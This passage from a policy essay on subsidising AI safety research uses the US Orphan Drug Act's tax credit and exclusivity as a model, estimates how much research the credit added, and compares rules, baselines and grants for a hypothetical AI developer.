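Since 1983 the US government has used the tax system to subsidise research that companies might otherwise avoid. An orphan drug treats a disease so rare that a company may not expect to earn back the cost of developing it. Congress passed the *Orphan Drug Act* (1983) to change that, and companies have since brought hundreds of these drugs to market. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel modelled their tax credit on the Act's.

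The orphan drug credit is an attractive model because big drug companies, like the leading AI developers, already had plenty of money. As Arbel puts it in the AI Frontiers essay, the credit solved a problem of allocation rather than financing, by changing where companies spent their next dollar. But some orphan drugs have earned billions, and economists have tried to work out how much of the research needed a subsidy.

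### What a company gets

A company first asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate its drug as a treatment for a particular rare disease. Under the 1983 law, it could then take off its tax bill 50% of the cost of human trials for that disease run before the FDA approved the drug. It couldn't claim costs covered by a grant, and it could claim foreign trials only if the United States had too few patients.

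A company that spent $10 million on trials got a $5 million credit and could deduct the other $5 million from its taxable income. Together, the credit and deduction covered roughly 70% of the cost, according to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*. In 2017 Congress cut the credit to 25%, starting with the 2018 tax year. ARI wants the same rate for AI.

The Act's other main reward is market exclusivity. For seven years after approving an orphan drug, the FDA won't approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. At first this protected only drugs that companies couldn't patent, but Congress extended it to all orphan drugs in 1985. In the subsidy test, the credit lowers *c*, while exclusivity raises *v* only for drugs that work and sell.

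Exclusivity matters less than it used to. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites a study which found that exclusivity outlasted the patents on half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but on only 18% of those approved from 2005 to 2014.

### From expected losses to a count of patients

The original law defined a rare disease as one for which there was "no reasonable expectation" that US sales of a drug would cover the cost of developing the drug and making it available. In other words, *v* had to be below *c*, ignoring foreign sales. A subsidy limited to such projects would pay no windfalls if the forecasts were honest.

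Companies hardly responded. Kesselheim (2010) explains in *Innovation and the Orphan Drug Act, 1983-2009* that officials found the test difficult to apply and manufacturers were wary of showing the government their financial projections. The economist Wesley Yin (2006) reports in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* that people blamed the weak response on the cost and difficulty of proving that a drug would lose money.

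In October 1984 Congress added a simpler test through the *Health Promotion and Disease Prevention Amendments of 1984*. A disease counted as rare if it affected fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The old test still applied to more common diseases, but a company developing a drug for a disease under the limit no longer had to say anything about its expected profits. The tax code kept the old definition until 1986, when Congress changed it too and backdated the change to 1983.

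The number had little to do with profit. Bagley and colleagues quote a government inspector who called it "an arbitrary ceiling", based on estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. Congress has kept it even though the US population has since grown by more than 90 million.

The FDA can check a patient count against medical studies without seeing a company's books. But revenue also depends on price. A drug that 250,000 people take at $200 a year each brings in $50 million and fails the patient-count test, although the company could still try the old test. A drug that 5,000 people take at $440,000 a year each brings in $2.2 billion and easily passes the patient-count test.

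Critics noticed this with Protropin, a growth hormone sold by Genentech. In a hearing record reproduced by Knowledge Ecology International, one critic argued that Genentech "certainly has a reasonable expectation" of recovering its costs. The critic thought there might be as many as 15,000 patients, less than a tenth of the limit.

### How much research the Act added

The FDA approved ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act. It approved 274 between 2006 and 2015, according to Bagley and colleagues. The raw counts make the increase look larger than it was. Kesselheim found that the 347 orphan approvals up to 2009 covered only 279 separate products, because the FDA can approve one drug for several diseases. The cancer drug Gleevec accounted for seven approvals. Of the 248 products with a known history, 34% were already on the market for another use.

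Researchers don't agree on the starting point either. Kesselheim counts 34 drugs from 1967 to 1983 that would have qualified, while *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* estimates 58. Also, once researchers had mapped the human genome in 2003, they could identify many more small groups of patients to treat, and companies might have developed drugs for some of them without the Act.

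To address this problem, Yin compared the number of new clinical trials for diseases that were rare enough to qualify with the number for diseases that were slightly too common. Scientific progress should have increased research on both groups, so an extra increase among the rare diseases was probably due to the Act. In the published study, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), Yin estimated that the Act increased trials for long-established rare diseases by 69%.

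So for every 100 trials companies would have run without the Act, they ran 169 with it. About 41% of the trials were additional, and the other 59% would have happened anyway. If every trial cost the same and companies claimed the 50% credit on all of them, each dollar of credit bought about 82 cents' worth of extra trials. That is better than the 54 cents in the travel agency example, but some of the effect probably came from exclusivity rather than the credit.

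The effect also varied with the size of the market. The increase in trials lasted for the more common of the rare diseases, but for the rarest, trials rose only briefly just after the Act, probably because companies finished developing drugs they had shelved as unprofitable. Yin's explanation is that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't increase sales, so it has less effect where a drug would earn little.

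#### Splitting a common disease into rare ones

Yin's 2006 draft also looked for relabeling. For example, a company with a drug for a disease that affects 300,000 people could seek approval for only a subgroup of 150,000 and claim the credit. Once the drug is on sale, doctors can legally prescribe it to the other 150,000.

The pattern of trials suggests companies did this. Trials for subgroups increased far more among diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than among larger ones, where a company has more to lose by limiting its official market. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs much more often than the number of patients in the approved subgroups would explain.

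Yin estimated that about 25 of every 100 trials the Act appeared to generate came from this kind of splitting. At least ten of those 25 were simply relabeled, because companies would have run them anyway for the larger disease. The rest tested drugs that companies wouldn't otherwise have developed, but Yin thought their markets were too large to justify the subsidy. These figures come from the draft and are less reliable than the published 69%.

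Splitting a disease can also be medically justified, because some patients have a genetic variant that makes a particular drug work for them. Yin estimated that better targeting accounted for about as many approved drugs as splitting for the credit did. The FDA had trouble telling the two apart because it couldn't observe a drug's true market when the company applied.

#### Was the research worth the windfalls?

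A credit can be worth its cost even if it pays for many trials that would have happened anyway. The Pacific Research Institute (2017), a think tank, quotes an estimate by the economist Frank Lichtenberg that each additional orphan drug approval ultimately prevents 499 deaths. Lichtenberg found that before the Act, deaths from rare diseases grew as fast as deaths from other diseases, and that in the five years after it, they grew more slowly.

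The Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion in orphan drug credits in 2017, when the rate was still 50%. If the credit led to five extra approvals that year, and each prevented 499 deaths, it cost about $920,000 per death prevented. That would be money well spent, even if most of it went to windfalls. But newer drugs may save fewer lives than the early ones, and the calculation excludes what patients and insurers pay for the drugs.

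### Soliris and the billion-dollar orphans

Those payments can be very large. Soliris, made by Alexion, treats an extremely rare blood disease and cost about $440,000 a year per patient in the United States. It earned $2.2 billion worldwide in 2014. At the US price, about 5,000 patients would have produced that revenue.

These figures don't include Alexion's own research costs, but Yin cites an estimate of $800 million for a typical new drug, with about two-thirds going to human trials. At the old 50% rate, the credit on such trials would be about $267 million, which Soliris earned in six weeks of 2014.

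At least eight orphan drugs each sold more than $1 billion worldwide in 2014. In one large US insurer's pharmacy claims, Bagley and colleagues found that orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs rose from 7.3% in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016. But they counted all sales of any drug with at least one orphan approval. Enbrel, for example, was already on sale for rheumatoid arthritis, which affects about 1.5 million Americans, when the FDA approved it for a rare form of childhood arthritis.

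Critics see such sales as a sign that taxpayers are funding research the market would have paid for. Tu, quoted in Medical Xpress (2023), points out that charging one person a million dollars brings in as much as charging a million people one dollar, and asks why the first company should get special help. Bagley and colleagues accept that companies would develop fewer orphan drugs without the incentives, but think the incentives matter less now that prices are so high. Makers of generic drugs often stay out of such small markets, so the original company may keep its monopoly long after its patents and exclusivity end. A credit for a drug with those prospects mostly subsidises research the company would have done anyway.

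Defenders of the Act reply that the prospect of profit attracted companies to rare diseases. The National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry group, credits the Act with treatments for hemophilia and cancers, and warns that weaker incentives could leave patients without important drugs. High profits later also don't prove that a company would have developed a drug without help, because most candidate drugs fail. By the end of 2009 the FDA had approved only 16% of the uses it had designated since 1983, although some of the others were still in development.

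A hypothetical drug has a one-in-six chance of success. The trials cost $100 million, and a successful drug would bring the company $540 million. The expected return is $90 million, so the company drops the project. A 25% credit cuts the company's cost to $75 million, and the company goes ahead. If the drug succeeds, it earns more than five times what the trials cost, and people looking only at its sales will conclude that it never needed a subsidy.

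This is a good defence of the early credits, given when few companies could have known that insurers would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to treat one patient. It is a weaker defence of credits for companies that started after insurers had paid that much for Soliris. As with RLHF between 2017 and 2022, a subsidy that was useful at first could become a windfall once companies knew the work was profitable.

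Patients gain from a good drug whether or not its developer needed the credit, as defenders can also point out, but a windfall to the developer doesn't help them. If Alexion would have developed Soliris without the credit, patients owe their treatment to Alexion's research, and the taxpayer added nothing. Where exclusivity keeps out a cheaper competitor, patients and insurers are worse off.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

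Congress hasn't tightened the credit in response to the criticism. The tax code's section on *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, updated through Public Law 119-99, lists no change to the rate since 2017.

Instead, the government has made orphan drugs more attractive in other ways. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, negotiates the prices of some expensive drugs but exempted drugs for a single rare disease. The July 2025 reconciliation law, which left out ARI's credit, extends the exemption, starting in 2028, to drugs that treat several rare diseases and nothing else. This raises *v* the most for drugs that already sell well. In October 2026 the FDA also announced a new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs. One analyst thought it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game" about approvals (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’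 continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

### What carries over to AI

Governments can't observe *v* in either industry. Drug companies didn't want to show officials their forecasts, and AI developers would probably be just as reluctant. Congress solved the problem for drugs by choosing a test that officials could check, and accepted that some profitable drugs would pass.

AI safety has no equivalent of the patient count. A filter against biological weapons might protect everyone or no one, depending on attacks that may never happen. The nearest substitute is a limit on the capabilities correlation, which, like the patient count, is measurable but a poor indicator of profit. But the correlation can change a great deal depending on which models are tested, whereas a company's choice of drugs to test doesn't change how many people have a disease. Even with the patient count,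 companies found ways to qualify by dividing diseases into smaller groups.

Safety spending is also harder to identify than spending on a clinical trial, because a single RLHF run can serve safety and sales at once. A trial has a start date, a named disease and a list of patients, and the Act covers it only to the extent that it relates to the rare disease.

A less obvious difference is that patients want orphan drugs and their insurers pay for them, so a company can charge a high price for a drug that helps very few people. The strangers whom an AI safeguard protects don't buy anything from the developer. Yin found that the credit had the least lasting effect where drugs had the smallest earning potential, and much of the safety work that most needs public money has almost no earning potential. A 25% credit would therefore copy the part of the Act that works worst for such projects, at half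 the rate Yin studied.

Exclusivity wouldn't fill the gap. If one developer had the sole right to use a safeguard for seven years, its competitors' models would be more dangerous in the meantime. Arbel suggests a milder version, in which developers patent safety methods but must license them to everyone for modest royalties. This could work for a method that makes products more reliable. But competitors have little reason to pay royalties on a safeguard that protects only strangers, unless the law requires them to use one.

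Yin suggested that a company pay a fee, or repay its credit, if an orphan drug's sales outside the approved use passed a set level, but warned that this could discourage companies from looking for new uses. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could have claimed a credit for RLHF in 2017 and repaid it once the technique made money, without any official having to predict ChatGPT. But the rule would be harder to apply to RLHF than to a drug. Soliris has its own price and sales figures, while a ChatGPT subscription has no separate charge for RLHF. A tax authority would have to put a number on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on that even after it happened.

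## One developer's claim judged under four rules

For a single developer, the rule that decides which safety work qualifies can change the cost of a tax credit by more than $20 million. The example here is invented, including the developer and all its figures. The developer claims a 25% credit on $100 million of work:

| Project | Spending without the credit | Spending with the credit | Additional spending |
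|---|---|---|---|
| General preference training | $40m | $40m | $0 |
| Fewer false answers | $20m | $20m | $0 |
| Refusals that protect the brand | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | $12m | $15m | $3m |
| Research on deceptive models | $8m | $10m | $2m |
| Free public safety tests | $4m | $5m | $1m |
| Total | $94m | $100m | $6m |

General preference training is ordinary RLHF, and the research on deceptive models is about deceptive alignment. The first three projects stay the same size because customers already pay for them. The other three each grow by a quarter, a slightly weaker response than reviews of ordinary research credits have found.

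### What each rule would pay for

All six projects qualify under a broad list like the one Haykel describes. The government pays $25 million and gets $6 million of additional work, or 24 cents per dollar.

Congress could instead use the correlation test to accept only work that is separable from capability. Preference training and the work on false answers would probably fail, because scores on the usual tests of both rise as models become more capable. The other four projects would qualify, and the cost would fall to $10 million. But $2.5 million of that would go to the brand refusals, which pass the test even though the developer would have paid for them anyway.

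A rule limited to work that mainly benefits third parties would also exclude the brand refusals. The strictest rule, copied from the original orphan drug law, accepts only work whose cost the developer doesn't expect to recover. It would exclude the misuse safeguards too, assuming they help the developer win cautious customers and will eventually pay for themselves.

| Rule | Qualifying spending | Cost to the government | Additional work | Additional work per dollar |
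|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list | $100m | $25m | $6m | 24 cents |
| Separable from capability | $40m | $10m | $6m | 60 cents |
| Mainly benefits third parties | $30m | $7.5m | $6m | 80 cents |
| No expectation of recovering costs | $15m | $3.75m | $3m | 80 cents |

Replacing the broad list with the third-party rule saves $17.5 million without losing any safety work. Choosing between the third-party rule and the cost-recovery rule is harder. Both yield 80 cents of work per dollar, but the third-party rule costs $3.75 million more and adds $3 million of misuse safeguards. Even if we count every credit dollar as lost, the extra cost is worth paying if those safeguards spare outsiders more than $3.75 million of harm. Preventing one attack could easily spare them that much, but there may never be an attack that only these safeguards would have stopped.

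The answer changes if the government forbids the sale of models without such safeguards. Suppose the developer would then spend the full $15 million on them even without a credit. The third-party rule still costs $7.5 million but produces only $3 million of extra work, or 40 cents' worth per dollar of credit. The cost-recovery rule still produces 80 cents' worth.

The cost-recovery rule also depends on which gains officials count. The developer would spend $12 million on deception research and public tests even without the credit, so it presumably expects some benefit, such as a better reputation or easier hiring of researchers. If officials could count those gains, only the $3 million of additional work would qualify, and the credit would cost $750,000. In practice they would probably count only sales, so all $15 million would qualify.

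### If the profitable projects grow too

The assumption that the first three projects don't respond to the credit is strong, because profitable work can also grow when it becomes cheaper, as the safety data did in the travel agency example.

Suppose all six projects respond equally to the credit. Without it, the developer would spend $32 million on preference training, $16 million on false answers and $8 million on brand refusals. The broad list then leads to $20 million of additional work for $25 million, or 80 cents per dollar. The other three rules also yield 80 cents per dollar, so this measure no longer helps Congress choose among the four.

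The broad list costs $17.5 million more than the third-party rule and adds $14 million of work that customers like. By the same test as before, each extra dollar of that work would have to bring outsiders $1.25 of benefit to justify the cost. Congress would therefore have to ask what the extra work does. Fewer false answers might help some people who never use the model, such as patients whose doctors rely on it, but more preference training could just as easily make the model more flattering.

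### Paying only for the increase

Even the third-party rule mostly pays for work that would have happened anyway, because the developer would have spent $24 million on those three projects without a credit. If the government pays only for spending above $24 million, the credit applies to $6 million of spending and costs $1.5 million. The developer still gets 25 cents for each extra dollar, so its incentive to expand the work is the same. Each dollar of credit then brings about $4 of additional work.

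In GAO's example of the company that planned to spend $1,000, setting the base at $1,000 likewise cuts the cost from $220 to $20 and removes the windfall.

But the government doesn't know that the right baseline is $24 million, and it may guess wrong. Suppose the developer's return on each further dollar falls steadily from $1 when it spends $24 million to 75 cents when it spends $30 million. The extra $6 million then returns $5.25 million, so the developer needs a credit of at least $750,000 to break even on it.

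| Baseline | Credit if the developer spends $30m | Developer's gain from the extra $6m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $2.5m | $0.75m | Developer spends $30m and gets a $1m windfall |
| $24m | $1.5m | $0.75m | Developer spends $30m |
| $27m | $0.75m | $0 | Developer breaks even |
| $28m | $0.5m | −$0.25m | Developer stays at $24m and claims nothing |

(With a baseline of $20 million, the developer would receive $1 million even if it did no extra work, so the table leaves that out of its gain.)

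Setting the baseline $4 million too low costs the government $1 million, but if it is $4 million too high, the public loses all $6 million of additional safety work. If that work is worth much to outsiders, an official who is unsure of the right baseline should choose a low one and accept some windfall to the developer.

The government also has to update the baseline. If each year's baseline is the previous year's spending, an extra dollar earns the developer 25 cents now but reduces next year's credit by 25 cents, so the developer gains little except getting the money earlier. A baseline that never changes becomes outdated. The regular version of the US research credit used companies' research spending from as far back as the 1980s, and GAO considered this an important reason why so much of the credit was a windfall.

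A baseline can remove much of a credit's incentive, as it does in the US. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the US credit's average effective rate on additional research is 8.2%, compared with headline rates of 20% and 14%. At 8.2%, the hypothetical developer would add about $2 million of safety work instead of $6 million.

A better baseline for a fast-growing developer might be a share of its research budget. If $24 million is 6% of a $400 million budget, the baseline would rise to $48 million when the budget doubles. The developer would then get no credit for safety work that grew only as fast as its other research. But it would still get a windfall if it had already planned to raise the share.

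### Moving $5 million into the misuse line

The developer can also raise its credit without doing more safety work. It could move $5 million of preference training, an eighth of that project, into the line for misuse safeguards, and argue that an eighth of the answers its contractors compared were about chemistry or computer security. If the contractors were only choosing the clearer explanation, the developer would be relabeling preference training as safeguard work.

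| Rule | Gain from moving $5m | What an auditor could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list | $0 | Whether the work took place | Very little, because nearly everything qualifies |
| Separable from capability | $1.25m | Scores on named tests across a fixed group of models | Which test fits a project, and how to divide shared costs |
| Mainly benefits third parties | $1.25m | Which attacks a safeguard blocks | Who benefits most from work with two purposes |
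| No expectation of recovering costs | $0 | Whether the developer sold the results or gave them away | What it expected to earn |
| Third-party rule above a $24m baseline | $1.25m | The same as the third-party rule, plus earlier accounts | What it would have spent without the credit |

Under the broad list, the developer gains nothing from this move because both projects already qualify. That rule is the easiest to audit and the most wasteful. The move also gains nothing under the cost-recovery rule, because misuse safeguards don't qualify. The developer would have to relabel the preference training as deception research instead, which would again bring $1.25 million. That label would be harder to justify, although a team studying how models learn to please their graders could make it sound plausible.

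Under the third-party rule, relabeling pays better than safety work. With the falling returns assumed above, the developer makes $750,000 from its $6 million of additional work, compared with $1.25 million from relabeling the $5 million. It can do both, in which case the credit costs $8.75 million for the same $6 million of work, and the government gets 69 cents of work per dollar instead of 80.

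With a baseline, the developer gains the same $1.25 million, but the credit rises from $1.5 million to $2.75 million. The ordinary research credit requires companies to classify earlier years the same way. Under that rule, if the developer had also done $5 million of similar preference training before the credit, the baseline would rise to $29 million and the developer would gain nothing from the move.

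The auditor could also sample the contractors' instructions. The work belongs at least partly in the misuse line if contractors had to reject answers that would help someone make a weapon, but not if they only had to pick the more useful answer. This is a fairer test than counting prompts about chemistry, but the auditor would still have to divide the cost of a shared training run between projects.

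Strict audits can also discourage real safety work. GAO found that disputes over documents left companies unsure how much research credit they would receive, which weakened the incentive. If the invented developer thinks it has an even chance of losing its claim, it will budget for a 25% credit as if it were worth 12.5%. With the falling returns assumed earlier, it would add $3 million of work instead of $6 million. Publishing clear rules about records before the work starts would reduce that loss.

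A government could try to avoid these arguments over spending by paying developers to reach a set level of safety. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of a paper written with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, compares the two approaches in a model of competing developers. In the model, subsidising developers certified to reach a safety threshold, or penalising those that fall short, can be much more effective than subsidising safety spending alone. But the certifier in the model judges developers by their spending plans, so a developer that can pass off preference training as a misuse safeguard might fool the certifier as well as the tax auditor.

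### Grants for work nobody can sell

Research with almost no commercial return, such as RLHF in 2017, would get little help from any of these credits, but a grant can pay its whole cost.

A recent example is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The project funds research on keeping AI systems under control and stopping them from attempting harmful actions. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a British government announcement from February 2026, puts the fund at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Microsoft are also among its backers.

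The institute says in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that universities and non-profit organisations typically get grants covering all eligible costs, while for-profit companies may instead get investment in return for a stake in the business. A company that sells AI models may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of certain public grants in three financial years. The invented developer spends $10 million a year on deception research, so this programme would hardly affect its budget.

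Excluding large developers from most of the money prevents many of the easiest windfalls, because nobody can submit a $40 million preference training budget. The spending rules also limit windfalls. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. Staff costs need a full audit trail. The recipient owns what it invents, but the project gets a free worldwide licence to use it.

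Applicants also have to explain why they need the money. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund asked more explicitly for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Under British law, subsidies in general should similarly change what the recipient does and should not normally cover costs it would have paid anyway.

Officials can't verify such an explanation any better than a tax authority could, but they read the proposal before the work begins and can turn it down. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The institute could follow up the 41 shortlisted proposals it didn't fund. If most went ahead with other money, many of the 60 grants were probably windfalls. The comparison would be rough, because the rejected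 proposals may have been weaker, but a credit open to every qualifying company produces no such group to compare.

The government could instead spend the $3.75 million that the cost-recovery rule costs on grants. If none of the funded work would otherwise have happened, the grants would fund $750,000 more additional research than the credit does. If a fifth of it would have happened anyway, the two would fund the same amount of additional research. With grants, officials can also choose the projects that are likely to benefit outsiders most, whereas the credit brings about projects that were already close to paying for themselves.

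The credit above a baseline still looks much cheaper, at $4 of work per dollar of subsidy, against at most $1 for a grant that pays the full cost. The developer pays the other 75 cents of each extra dollar of work, which it will do only if it expects to get at least that much back. A baseline credit therefore suits misuse safeguards that nearly pay for themselves, and a grant suits research that no developer could justify to its investors.

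Grant-funded safety work can still overlap with commercial work. One of the 60 projects, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is testing a more predictable way to train models. It will also examine whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance. Another, by the non-profit LawZero, includes a system for judging how trustworthy web information is, which could make a model's answers more accurate. Developers might well want both, but neither team has a chatbot whose revenue would already pay for the work.

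Developers may also influence which projects get funded. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. A developer could therefore favour research that helps its products, although some of the money it spent would be its own. Independent reviewers, publication and the project's right to use the results make this less worrying than a tax credit that lets developers choose all the work.

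A bigger limitation is scale. The fund averages roughly £450,000 per project, and researchers outside the leading companies may not have the access they need to the most advanced models. The programme is also an unreliable source of long-term support. The February announcement promised a second round that summer, but according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

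Of the six invented projects, the free public tests would be easiest for a government to take over, because it can build and publish tests itself. It can also keep some of its questions secret, which it can't do if it pays a developer to write them. In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute's testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).
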